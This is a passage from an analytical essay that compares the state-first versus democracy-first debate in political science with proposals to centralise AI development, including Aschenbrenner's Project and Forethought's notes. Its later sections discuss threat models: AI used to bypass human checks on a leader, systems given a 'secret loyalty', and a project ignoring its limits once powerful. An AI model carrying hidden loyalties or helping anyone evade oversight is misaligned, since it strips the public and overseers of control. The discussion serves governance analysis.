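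Fukuyama acknowledges that these countries also differed in ways other than the order of events. Britain and the United States industrialised early, and their growing cities produced new professionals and business owners who wanted better government. In Greece and southern Italy, villagers moved to the city and brought village politics with them. Foreign powers gave Greece its first king and kept interfering afterwards, so many Greeks saw the state as a tool of outsiders. Fukuyama also gives weight to Protestant religion and to how far people trust strangers. With five countries and at least four explanations, nobody can say how much the order alone mattered. The mechanism is still plausible, and Prussia and the United States illustrate it well.

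### The price of Prussia's order

The autonomy that kept patronage appointees out of the Prussian state also kept elected politicians from controlling it. In The American Interest, Fukuyama writes that Prussia carried this autonomy too far, and that elected leaders found it impossible to control the military. His diagram of Germany's development shows state building having a negative effect on accountability. He thinks the bureaucracy did help the rule of law, because it governed through regular rules and saw itself as guardian of the public interest, but the state did not accept that it had to answer to voters.

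Fukuyama blames Germany's strong, autonomous state for helping to drive the country into the First World War and then for undermining the Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed. Liberal democracy was fully established only in 1949, after Germany had lost two world wars and foreign armies had occupied it. The Prussian state did not mature into an accountable one, and the good administration that West Germany inherited is very poor evidence that a strong state will in time accept limits.

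"Inoculated" is therefore too favorable a word, because the same rules that stop a minister from appointing his friends can also stop him from removing officials who ignore him. Anyone who wants to protect an AI authority from party politics would face the same problem and would have to decide, before its staff become hard to overrule, who can overrule them.

### How the United States repaired its civil service

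Patronage harmed the Union war effort early in the American Civil War, when Lincoln handed out commands as political favours and some of the politicians who received them soon lost battles. By the 1880s, railways had joined the country into one market, and professionals and businesses that wanted competent government had little stake in patronage. After a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President Garfield, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which established the principle of hiring federal officials on merit. Theodore Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson later did much to extend it.

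Reform in the United States was slow. Fukuyama dates the end of federal patronage to the New Deal of the 1930s, and the party machines in New York and Chicago survived until the 1960s. Reformers had to compete with those machines for the support of new immigrants, and some railway companies had learned to profit from patronage and saw no reason to end it. Courts, state governments and a divided Congress also impeded reform. Britain moved faster because its elite was small and a parliamentary majority could act on its own. It also had less to undo, because its parties had never used patronage to reward a mass electorate.

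Americans put up with bad government for half a century and Prussia did not, which is a fair argument for building the state first. But Americans could vote out their leaders throughout those years (though most Black Americans in the South could not vote for much of the period), and the reform did not require a war or a dictator. Patronage in the post office also seems far less harmful than what happened in Germany between 1914 and 1945.

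Growing wealth also helped. In *Why Is Democracy Performing So Poorly?* (2015), Fukuyama argues that democracy encourages clientelism when people are poor but may lead to better government as they get richer, because a small payment no longer buys their vote. He dates the last Taiwanese election with widespread clientelism to the early 1990s. Greece and Italy show that wealth does not automatically end clientelism.

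The United States also inherited the Common Law from England, along with police and courts that could convict people who broke the rules, an advantage that many new democracies lack. Law therefore came first in the United States, then voting, then a modern bureaucracy. The country became a democracy before it had a modern state, but the state it started with could already enforce the law.

### From the history to policy

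Fukuyama does not recommend Prussia's sequence as a policy, partly because countries rarely manage it. In The American Interest, he points out that many poor countries have built dictatorships that survive by repression and bribery, but hardly any has built a disciplined bureaucracy that governs by clear rules. The old monarchies in Prussia and Britain also had some legitimacy, whereas most post-colonial dictators came to power through coups or elite power grabs. He also thinks voting has value in itself, because it recognises citizens as people with a say in their common life, even if they sometimes choose badly. A country that postpones elections denies its citizens that recognition and will probably not develop a civil service like Prussia's.

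In *Liberalism versus State-Building*, Fukuyama argued against Carothers that a country needs to be a coherent nation before it develops a bureaucracy or holds elections. Creating a nation, he argued, usually means changing borders or moving populations, which seldom happens without violence. African countries have followed a norm against changing their borders, and he thinks this has in effect prevented them from building the state, law and democracy in sequence.

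This argument is grim, and its practical implications are unclear. Fukuyama's own examples include a gentler method: Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, spread Swahili as a common language and worked against tribal politics. Fukuyama contrasts the result with the ethnic conflict around elections in Kenya. He also said that Sudan should never have existed within its old borders, but changing the border did not create a coherent nation. South Sudan became independent in July 2011, two months after his remark, and was in its own civil war by the end of 2013.

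War does not reliably produce capable states either. The strategist Edward Luttwak suggested, half seriously, that outsiders should "give war a chance" in weak states. Fukuyama replies that peoples in Papua New Guinea fought one another for some 40,000 years without forming a state, and that Latin America's wars left the old elites in power. Norway, Finland and Iceland got clean governments without the wars that Sweden and Denmark fought.

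Fukuyama has consistently worried about weak states since *State-Building* (2004), but his advice about what to build first has become clearer. When a questioner in 2011 suggested that struggling countries should pursue the rule of law, he replied that they needed law and a state "simultaneously". By 2015 he was complaining that state capacity in new democracies had not kept up with what voters demanded. The United States had organised elections in Afghanistan and Iraq, but neither country had acquired a state that could defend its territory or deliver services fairly. Even so, Fukuyama concluded that many countries would have to build modern states at the same time as democracy and the rule of law. Afghanistan and Iraq also do little to support building the state first, because outsiders spent enormous sums on state-building there and it still failed.

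Some critics think Fukuyama gives the state too much credit even as an account of history. Alina Mungiu-Pippidi (2015), in *The Evolution of Political Order*, argues that the evidence does not support putting state capacity ahead of the other parts of good government. The World Bank's measures of six of these parts, including the rule of law and the control of corruption, correlate at around 90 per cent. She finds no country today that combines high state capacity with favouritism as the norm, and concludes that capacity results from constraints on rulers. The correlation cannot establish that, since it would look much the same if states had become capable first and controlled corruption later. China, which has a very capable state and a great deal of corruption, is also hard to fit into her account.

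Mungiu-Pippidi doubts that anyone can easily find another country that, like the United States, succeeded in granting the vote first and building an autonomous state later. Australia and New Zealand look like candidates. Victoria and New South Wales gave men the vote in the 1850s but reformed their public services only in the 1880s and 1890s. New Zealand gave all men the vote in 1879 but didn't put its civil service under an independent commissioner until 1912. Both countries had inherited British law and administration, so their success doesn't prove that any country could do the same, but it does make it less likely that the United States was a fluke.

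Fukuyama's history therefore supports "state first" only in the fairly specific sense that it helps to have professional officials in place before parties start competing for mass votes. It does not support leaving those officials, or the people who command them, above the law for a time, and China and Prussia are evidence against that.

Fukuyama's most useful modern example may be Georgia, which built state capacity while continuing to hold elections. After the Rose Revolution of 2003, Mikheil Saakashvili's government raised police salaries tenfold, created new police units and made a show of arresting former officials and businessmen. By several measures, Georgia went from one of the most corrupt countries of the former Soviet Union to one of the least. Fukuyama uses this to argue that good government needs coercion as well as transparency, and he is probably right. But the government also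 came to abuse its new police powers, and voters removed it in 2012. They could do so because Georgia had not postponed elections until the police were reformed. Critics have since accused the party that replaced it of abuses of its own.

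## The critics: building the state and its limits together

Sequencing relies on an autocrat to build the institutions that will later restrain him. Carothers calls sequencing a "fallacy" in the title of his 2007 article, where he argues that very few autocrats will build such institutions.

Carothers was answering people who saw real dangers in quick elections. Zakaria had watched newly elected leaders restrict rights in countries from Peru to Kazakhstan. Mansfield and Snyder thought that democratising states were prone to conflict. The law professor Amy Chua argued that introducing democracy and free markets together leads to ethnic conflict where an ethnic minority dominates the economy. Carothers takes these risks seriously, but he objects to delaying elections as the remedy because it leaves the work of building law and administration to the kind of government with the least reason to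 do it.

### Why autocrats make poor builders

Carothers (2009), in *Rule of Law Temptations*, points out that independent judges and political rights threaten an autocrat's power. An autocrat may like courts that enforce debts and jail thieves, but a judge who can overturn an unlawful arrest can also release the leader of the opposition. So autocrats who promise the rule of law tend to deliver only rule by law, using the law to govern others without being bound by it themselves. Vladimir Putin came to office promising a rule-of-law presidency. China's leaders responded to public anger about corruption with some legal reforms but kept restricting political competition.

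Carothers doubts that wanting economic growth will lead autocrats to build courts that investors can trust. He argues that economies can grow without much progress towards the rule of law, so a ruler who wants growth has little need to limit his own power. China's growth since the 1980s supports him on this.

Carothers makes a similar argument about administration. An effective state has some independence and authority, so it could rival the ruler. If a president has to hire tax inspectors by examination, he can't give the jobs to his supporters, and the inspectors may refuse to ruin a businessman who funds his opponents. This premise is weaker than the one about law. The rulers of Qin and Prussia needed armies to survive, so they wanted competent officials badly enough to give up some patronage. His argument works best for rulers who don't fear conquest, and few autocrats since 1945 have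 had to.

Some autocrats have nevertheless kept their promises to build the state and the law. Carothers thinks they are poor guides, because most of them ruled a small group of Asian countries that were "exceptional in various ways". In Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, generations of authoritarian rulers claimed to be strengthening the state and left it weak. Calling the counterexamples exceptional is too convenient unless someone explains what made them so. South Korea and Taiwan were exceptional in obvious ways, and few dictators elsewhere are in the same position. Both faced a hostile neighbour that claimed their territory, depended on American protection, and had carried out land reforms that broke the power of the old landlords.

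Carothers also thinks that delay tends to have no end. Sequencing gives an autocrat a respectable reason to block democracy, and Chinese officials and Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak both used it. Mubarak ruled for almost thirty years before protesters drove him out in 2011, and two years later the army overthrew his elected successor. If the coup proves that Egypt was not ready for elections, as someone who favours sequencing could say, then three decades of waiting had not made it ready.

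No one, including American officials who favour delay, can reliably make a country's citizens wait for democracy. When Suharto's government collapsed in 1998, Indonesians pushed for elections without asking whether the country met the usual preconditions. Carothers argues that advocates of sequencing exaggerate how much outsiders decide, since democratisation usually happens because citizens want political power.

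Sequencing is attractive because it promises to put newly empowered voters and leaders into "a sturdy cage built of laws and institutions", a phrase Wilson (2012) quotes from the 2007 article. But the autocrat who builds these constraints for his successors is not bound by them himself.

### Whether elected governments do better

Carothers compares elected governments with autocrats, so his case also depends on elected governments being better at building the state. He argues that they are, because a change of government breaks up the networks of people who have captured parts of the state, and a free press reports abuses. He adds that elected governments, unlike autocrats, face no "intrinsic or structural clash" between the rule of law and their hold on power.

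That last claim is too strong. An elected president who expects to lose the next election, or to face prosecution after it, has good reason to weaken the courts. Carothers himself gives the example of Hugo Chávez, who won office by denouncing corruption in Venezuela and then presided over at least as much of it. More recently, in *Tom Carothers Says We Misunderstand Democratic Backsliding* (2025), an episode of the Democracy Paradox podcast, he attributes the decline of many democracies to "the failure of democracies to constrain power". If he is right, something besides elections has to hold leaders to limits. The comparison still favours Carothers, because an elected leader who attacks the courts usually has opponents who can organise against him.

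Carothers also disputes the history. Advocates of sequencing often say that Western countries established the rule of law first and democracy afterwards. He calls this "largely a myth" and uses the United States as his example. It had frontier justice and slavery in the nineteenth century, and he thinks both law and democracy worked reasonably well only in the twentieth. Fukuyama thinks law came first in the United States, because it inherited the Common Law. The two are using different thresholds for the rule of law. Before mass voting, courts could enforce a contract in Boston but did not protect a Black farmer in Mississippi. It is hard to assess whether law came first without specifying how much law is meant and whom it must protect.

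### Gradualism

Carothers's alternative, which he calls gradualism, introduces political competition and legal limits step by step while the state is still being built. Immediate elections fill the top office first, possibly before there are parties, newspapers or an electoral commission that anyone trusts. Under gradualism, an authoritarian government might first have to allow independent associations and media, and then local elections. Where a government already holds elections but tilts them in its own favour, Carothers wants outsiders to help make the competition more meaningful.

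He thinks the right pace depends on a country's income, how concentrated its sources of wealth are, its ethnic and other divisions, its past experience of political pluralism, and whether its neighbours are democracies. In his view, these factors can help or hinder democracy, but none makes it certain or impossible. He thinks some countries should move quickly to free elections, while in others he sees no movement towards pluralism to build on.

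Gradualism could take thirty years, just as sequencing could. But under gradualism, the ruler would face some organised opposition and independent reporting throughout, which would make it harder for him to take personal control of the new institutions.

Gradualism can also be delayed endlessly, because an autocrat can allow the first step and refuse the next. China introduced elections for village committees in the late 1980s and has never extended competitive elections to the national government. Carothers (2003), in *Is Gradualism Possible*, had already asked whether gradualism was feasible in the Middle East, and China's village elections suggest that it is feasible only in some cases. Gradualism worked better in Taiwan, where the ruling party let people elect county magistrates from 1950, although it kept martial law until 1987. People often cite Taiwan as an example of building the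 state first, but it also had nearly four decades of limited elections before it became a democracy.

### The exchange of July 2007

The public argument began on 30 January 2007 at an event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Debating the "Sequencing Fallacy"* (2007). Snyder stressed the great harm done by failed democratisation and suggested that the United States and others give elections less priority. The *Journal of Democracy* published a written exchange in July.

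Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, repeated their warning about war, which Narang and Nelson later challenged. They added that countries with a functioning bureaucracy and the basics of a sound legal system have often democratised peacefully. They argued that outsiders should therefore encourage institutions before mass elections "whenever possible". They also claimed that the wrong order mobilises illiberal groups that can block democracy for a long time. If nationalists win the first election and fill the army and broadcasting service with their own people, a country may be worse off than if it had waited.

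The political scientist Sheri Berman disagreed about how lasting such damage is. Her *Lessons from Europe* (2007), published alongside Carothers's original article, examined how today's stable democracies developed. Most went through conflict, and many through violence. After its revolution in 1789, France went through two empires, a restored monarchy, several republics and the Vichy dictatorship before adopting its present constitution in 1958. Replying to Mansfield and Snyder in *Exchange* (2007), Berman argued that such failures were part of how Europeans discredited and eventually removed their old rulers. She saw little point in waiting for ideal conditions, because Europe's democracies had developed without them.

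This is a good reason not to give up on a country after one failed attempt, but it has a serious weakness as evidence about causes. Berman starts with countries that became stable democracies, so almost any earlier disaster can look like a useful step toward that outcome. Russia's brief opening in 1917 led to seventy years of Communist rule. Germans may have learned from their failure in 1933, but nobody would choose to learn through the war it led to, which killed tens of millions of people.

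In *Democracy First or State First*, Moller notes that both camps in the debate assume European states formed centuries before democracy, which he thinks misrepresents the Western sequence. Whether he is right depends largely on whether medieval parliaments count as democratic. They represented nobles, clergy and towns, and gave most people no vote, but they could refuse kings money long before kings had modern bureaucracies.

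In *The Debate on "Sequencing"*, Carothers (2007) replied that Mansfield and Snyder had misdescribed his analysis and failed to address its two central claims. He had argued that authoritarian rule is inherently at odds with building a democratic state, and that introducing democracy gradually is more promising than putting it off indefinitely.

Neither side gave up its main claim, but each conceded more to the other than the word "fallacy" suggests. Carothers accepted that democratisation needs a minimally functioning state, that social conditions affect its chances, and that new democracies struggle with law and corruption. Mansfield and Snyder called for their preferred order "whenever possible", implying that it is sometimes unavailable, as it was in Indonesia. Berman saw "fewer dangers" in early experiments, implying that some remained. Fukuyama largely sided with Carothers but insisted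 that a country must first become a coherent nation.

Mansfield and Snyder argued that a country with good institutions can democratise more safely. Carothers was right that this missed his point, which was that a dictatorship is unlikely to produce those institutions. The two claims can both be true. If they are, a country with weak institutions has no safe option, and the choice depends on whether a bad election is a worse risk than a dictator who builds nothing. In *Prone to Violence*, Mansfield and Snyder had advised governments to "be patient and get the sequence right", but patience helps only if somebody is building institutions in the meantime.

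### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a stronger rival theory in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that state capacity and society's power to check the state grow together, each prompting the other, a view known as co-evolution. In their account, building the state first can put a country on a path away from accountable government.

They call the state "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's book. A Despotic Leviathan is a state that society cannot control, as in China. An Absent Leviathan means there is little or no state, and custom and kinship keep order. Their examples include the Tiv of Nigeria, whose customs stopped anyone from becoming powerful enough to rule the rest. A Shackled Leviathan is a state that can enforce laws and provide services, but that people can restrain through elections, courts, protest and their own organisations. The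 book adds a Paper Leviathan, found in much of Latin America and Africa, which is both despotic towards its citizens and incompetent.

Their diagram plots the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state and its elites on the vertical axis. A narrow corridor runs diagonally towards the top right. Countries above it have despotic states, those below it have absent states, and those inside it have shackled states. Arrows show where each country is heading. Inside the corridor, both powers increase. Above it, the arrows lead towards a dominant state and a feeble society, and below it, towards a society that never develops much of a state.

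Acemoglu and Robinson explain movement inside the corridor with the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Suppose a government creates a national tax office. Taxpayers have more reason to organise, and they demand a say in how the government spends the money. Once they have a say, they may trust the government enough to pay for schools. The schools need more officials, and people then want some control over those officials too.

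Sequencing would take a country straight up the diagram and turn right later. But a state that moves far enough up without society moving right leaves the corridor, after which the arrows lead away from it. (An AI authority that needed few workers or taxpayers could move up very quickly.)

Acemoglu and Robinson set out the reason in a separate formal paper, *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023), in which the state and civil society both invest in power. Each has to invest to keep up when they are evenly matched, but if one gets far ahead, the other gives up because its efforts achieve little.

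A textbook contest, much simpler than their model, shows the effect. Suppose the state and society compete for something worth 100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. At first, a unit of effort costs each side 1. Then the state closes newspapers and jails organisers, which raises society's cost per unit to 4. The table shows the level of effort that is best for each side, given the other's effort.

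| | Evenly matched | State far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of effort, state | 1 | 1 |
| Cost per unit of effort, society | 1 | 4 |
| **State's effort** | 25 | 16 |
| **Society's effort** | 25 | 4 |
| State's chance of winning | 50% | 80% |

Each side adds effort until another unit is worth only what it costs. With efforts of 16 and 4, another unit is worth 100 × 4 ÷ 20² = 1 to the state and 100 × 16 ÷ 20² = 4 to society, which matches their costs. Society's effort falls sharply. The state's effort also falls, from 25 to 16, even though its own costs haven't changed, because it can win more often with less effort. In Acemoglu and Robinson's full model, these efforts accumulate into lasting power, and states that compete with a strong society end up with more capacity than despotic ones. If that is right, building the state before its limits is not the best way to increase its capacity.

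### Athens through the corridor

Athens is one of the book's main examples. Around 600 BC it was near the bottom left of the diagram, with a weak government, feuding aristocratic families, and poor farmers who could be enslaved for unpaid debts. In 594 BC Solon cancelled debts and banned loans secured on a person's freedom, which moved Athens to the right. He also let any citizen prosecute on behalf of someone wronged, which made the courts more useful and gave ordinary people some power over the rich.

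The tyrant Peisistratus and his sons then ruled for most of the period from 546 to 510 BC. Peisistratus taxed farm produce and sent judges around the countryside, which moved Athens up. After the tyranny, Cleisthenes replaced the old kinship tribes with ten new ones based on where people lived, and used them to organise both the army and a council of 500 citizens. These changes moved Athens up and to the right at the same time. Athenians could also vote each year on whether to hold an ostracism, which sent one politician into exile for ten years. A century after Solon, Athens had a far more capable state, and citizens had far more control over its leaders, though women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote.

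The tyranny complicates the example. For more than thirty years, Athenians had no lawful way to remove their ruler, and a Spartan army drove out the last of the family. Either Athens left the corridor and came back with foreign help, or it stayed inside because its citizens had kept enough power since Solon. Their revolt against a Spartan-backed faction two years after the expulsion favours the second reading. But the revolt came after the tyranny, and someone placing Athens on the diagram in 530 BC might well have put it among the despotic states.

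### Elections that build the state

In *State or Democracy First?* (2014), Sebastián Mazzuca and Gerardo Munck challenge the idea that state-building and democratisation must follow a universal order. They argue that a country need not solve all the problems of its state before it democratises, and that democracy can sometimes help to solve them. South Africa is an example. The apartheid government had split off ten "homelands" for Black South Africans and treated four of them as independent countries. The interim constitution brought all ten back into South Africa in April 1994, during the first election open to everyone. Reuniting the territory was a basic task of state-building, and it is hard to see how a government that denied most South Africans the vote could have done it peacefully.

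Dan Slater's *Can Leviathan Be Democratic?* (2008) uses evidence from Southeast Asia to describe three ways elections add to state capacity. Competition for votes encourages politicians to build mass parties, and a ruling party with a branch in every district can help the government carry out its decisions there. Elections require a list of voters, so officials have to find and register people the state had barely known about. Elections also give national leaders a reason to intervene against local bosses who control the vote in their areas.

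Indonesia registered about 43 million voters for its 1955 election, ten years after it declared independence. Finding them across thousands of islands gave the state knowledge it could also use for schooling and taxation.

Slater adds that elections have these effects only when large numbers of ordinary people are politically organised. The Philippines held elections under American rule from 1907, but landowning families dominated them and used public office to protect their own local power. Slater therefore disagrees with Huntington, who feared mass participation where institutions are weak. He argues that participation can help create the institutions.

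A state built through elections may not remain accountable. A government can use a voter register to find its opponents, and a party that reaches every village can become very hard to defeat. Malaysia's ruling coalition, under successive names, held national power from independence in 1957 until 2018. Indonesia's president dissolved the elected parliament in 1960. Slater's argument weakens the case for postponing elections to build state capacity first, but a country that takes his advice still has to prevent the first winners from undermining later elections.

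### Can co-evolution be wrong?

Ancient China fits the critics' argument well, because its state became much stronger than society and remained so. South Korea is harder for them to explain. On a simple reading of the corridor theory, Koreans should have been too discouraged to challenge their state, which was far stronger than organised society under the military-backed governments of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1980 the army crushed an uprising in Gwangju, yet seven years later mass protests secured a direct presidential election.

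In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a country can enter the corridor from above if society grows stronger, the state weakens, or changing economic conditions widen the corridor. Industrialisation gave South Korea large numbers of factory workers, students and city-dwellers who could organise, so the theory is consistent with what happened. But the despotic state promoted that industrialisation. A defender of sequencing could describe the same events as the state first making the country rich and its people then demanding democracy, and the diagram is consistent with that account too.

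*An Elephant's Graveyard* contrasts China today with South Korea and Taiwan, and finds little sign that China's economic transition is leading to a democratic one. The corridor theory is compatible with both outcomes, since growth might strengthen society enough in one country and not in another. It also allows war to have different effects. In the book, military pressure pushed Prussia towards despotism, helped Switzerland into the corridor, and left Montenegro without much of a state, because the three started from different positions. This is plausible, and better than claiming that war always builds states. But if one cause can have three different effects, researchers have to establish each country's starting position without looking at how it turned out.

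The book mostly infers them from the history it is trying to explain. There is no agreed unit for the power of society, and the edges of the corridor can move. The loosest version of the co-evolution claim is nearly impossible to refute, because almost every successful democracy has developed both a stronger state and a stronger society over a few centuries, whichever led at a given moment.

The formal model is easier to prove wrong, because it predicts that shackled states end up more capable than despotic ones. Rich democracies do generally collect a larger share of national income in tax than China does, as the model predicts. But they are also richer, and their voters have asked for pensions and health care, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. A better test would rate the strength of unions, churches, newspapers and local assemblies in many countries in, say, 1960, without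 using anything that happened later. If countries with a strong state and a weak society became accountable as often as countries where the two were evenly matched, Acemoglu and Robinson would be wrong about the danger of letting the state get ahead.

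## Proposals to centralize AI first, and the objections

Acemoglu and Robinson would want any authority over AI to grow no faster than the public's power to check it. People who want to centralise AI development are willing to let the authority get ahead for a while, because they expect that otherwise nobody will be in control. Their case needs four premises:

1. Nobody can govern dangerous AI while many companies and countries are building it.
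2. Limits bind only an authority that has control.
3. Insisting on limits now would delay control.
4. Whoever has control will accept limits later, or somebody will be able to impose them.

This argument is a reconstruction whose premises combine Huntington's reasoning with the reasons that supporters of centralisation give. The best-known proposal for a national AGI project cites neither Huntington nor Fukuyama and never sets out the argument in these steps.

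Madison's point that an authority must exist before it can be limited is not, by itself, a reason to delay the limits. The case for waiting rests entirely on the claim that insisting on limits would delay control. This argument holds only if dangerous AI will arrive before legislators can agree on who may overrule the new authority. And unless the authority will accept limits later or others can impose them, it is an argument for putting someone in charge permanently.

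### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known proposal in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might not own any of it, and he compares the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

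Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues that the Project is the only sane option. He thinks private companies cannot protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Chinese spies, and that competition could push them to neglect safety. Regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. In his example, there are signs in some measurements that the next system may be unsafe, and someone must decide whether to delay training it by three months while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command to make such decisions, though he is not confident that a government project would make them well.

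Aschenbrenner's view of limits is nearly the opposite of Huntington's. He wants the American government to control the most powerful AI because it is the one authority whose limits have a long record. He calls this argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. He says American courts, laws and military norms have checked the government's power for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

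This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, to a chief executive. It is a weaker argument for trusting a president with superintelligence, because the old limits on presidents depend on people who can refuse orders. One of the checks Aschenbrenner lists is that generals will not follow illegal orders. Yet he warns in a footnote that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president who controlled the Project might not need the generals for the same reason.

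*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published in July 2026 on the blog Windows on Theory, raises the same worry about government in general. If a government used AI systems to pursue its political opponents, those systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. The essay adds that Congress and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may struggle to check an executive that acts at the speed of AI.

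Aschenbrenner postpones limits mostly by not specifying them. He asks how the checks and balances would work and says that hardly anyone has tried to find out. He expects Congress to be involved, partly because it would have to provide the money. In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and suggests Senate confirmation for the AI project's key officials. He also expects private companies to develop civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed", but does not say who would decide that it had.

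His timetable also weakens the case for waiting to impose constraints. He wants the government to start early because it will need a couple of years to secure the labs, brief officials and build a working organisation. Congress could use the same two years to decide who can dismiss the Project's director and who can inspect its work. The companies had not merged by November 2026, but his forecast runs to 2028.

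Other supporters focus on theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. It notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". If China does have that access, the worry about AI being in many hands is justified, because a company cannot control who uses a model once a foreign government has a copy. But that is a reason to guard the model weights, and Congress could require that of five companies as well as one.

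Limits can also be designed while a centralized project is still hypothetical and nobody has a job in it to protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features for the project.

### An interim authority

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered a more carefully limited arrangement. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that whoever builds AGI first must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. AI might then speed up AI research until progress runs away, in what is called an intelligence explosion. The board could end up controlling systems able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly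 and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one. Forethought admits that this scenario is speculative but thinks it deserves serious attention.

Forethought argues that if this might happen, several governments should lead the first AGI project, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can oppose it. The governments should be democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global body to work. Each country's vote should have a fixed weight. Otherwise, a country could gain votes by increasing its population, which might by then include digital people.

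Forethought also proposes that the project's governance be "explicitly interim". The members would sign a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Forethought's reason for waiting is different from Huntington's. It argues that designing a permanent world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from AGI.

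Forethought's proposal would postpone much less than Aschenbrenner's Project. The votes, the rival governments and the expiry date would all exist from the start, and only the permanent constitution would come later. Forethought argues only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are desirable all things considered. The note is presented as unfinished work from a line of research that its author doesn't currently plan to continue.

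The expiry date is hard to rely on in the scenario Forethought worries about, since a project that could disarm every other country could also ignore a treaty. The members might enforce the date on one another if each kept control of something the project needed, such as chip factories. But if all of them liked the arrangement, nobody outside could make them change it. The agreement would also have to specify what happens when the talks fail. If the old rules continue, the government that benefits most from them can keep them by refusing every new proposal.

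Forethought wants countries outside the coalition to receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, but little formal power if they are authoritarian. It plays down this exclusion by arguing that going from one ruler to a project that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. The first step may well matter more for moral diversity, which is the subject of the calculation, but this is unlikely to reassure the billions of people who would have no vote.

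### Public ownership

Some 2026 proposals for government control have little to do with establishing order. The policy analyst Adam Thierer reviews them in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. News reports said that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or splitting profits.

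A public stake is mainly a response to private wealth and power, because it changes who profits from AI and who votes at shareholder meetings. The first premise doesn't support it, since several companies would still be competing if the government owned half of each. A stake could even make the government a worse regulator, because the government would lose money whenever it blocked the sale of a product.

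Thierer opposes both what he calls "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI firms outright, and the "soft" kind, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. He argues that markets reveal what works because many companies try different things, and that officials who co-owned AI firms would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows dangers to free speech. He would address worries about AI with taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

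This argument is convincing for translation software and coding assistants, where a bad product loses customers and does little other harm. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because a single company's failure might cause a disaster. But someone who worries about pathogens could still favour Thierer's alternative, general regulation. A supporter of centralisation therefore has to argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that regulation would be too slow or too weak.

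### Whether one project would be safer

Just over a year before its note on world government, Forethought examined the case for merging the Western AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). Its best guess is that centralisation would probably be bad overall. It is more confident that the answer is very uncertain, and thinks nobody should feel sure that centralising would be good.

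A merger would end the race among Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The race with China would continue even after a successful merger in the West, because at least two countries would still be building dangerous AI. This is a serious problem for the first premise. Pooling its chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China could pool its chips too, and a single American project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Pausing could also be politically harder after the government had told voters that the project existed to beat China.

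The effect on theft is also unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and would probably get the government's best protection. But it would be the world's most valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start sooner. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. That weakens the case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which is mostly about China.

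Forethought sees concentration of power as the clearest drawback of a single project. When several companies compete, each has people who understand the technology and have a reason to expose a rival's misconduct. The companies also have to sell access to their best systems to keep up with one another. A single project would not have to, and could keep its most capable AI for itself and the officials it works with. Somebody could also more easily give its systems a secret loyalty, because fewer independent experts could notice it.

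Forethought considers how a good design might reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the central project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But these would be policies, which are easier to remove than pressure from competitors. Forethought says it has seen no plan that is nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

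Enforcement is also a problem for people who want limits from the beginning. A project that accepts an inspector at the start could still lock him out in its fifth year. Limits are easier to get early, while the project is weak and needs money and permission, but keeping them in force requires other people who still have power of their own when the project tries to break the rules. Acemoglu and Robinson say much the same about states.

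Having several AI projects would not guarantee that each could be restrained. If one company's systems improved far faster than everyone else's, its competitors might be unable to restrain it, and its formal checks would probably be weaker than a government's. Forethought's 2026 note considers a private company the least likely candidate for a world government, but only because the company's own government could take control of it. Critics of centralisation may therefore still need a state that can intervene.

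### Kokotajlo's change of mind

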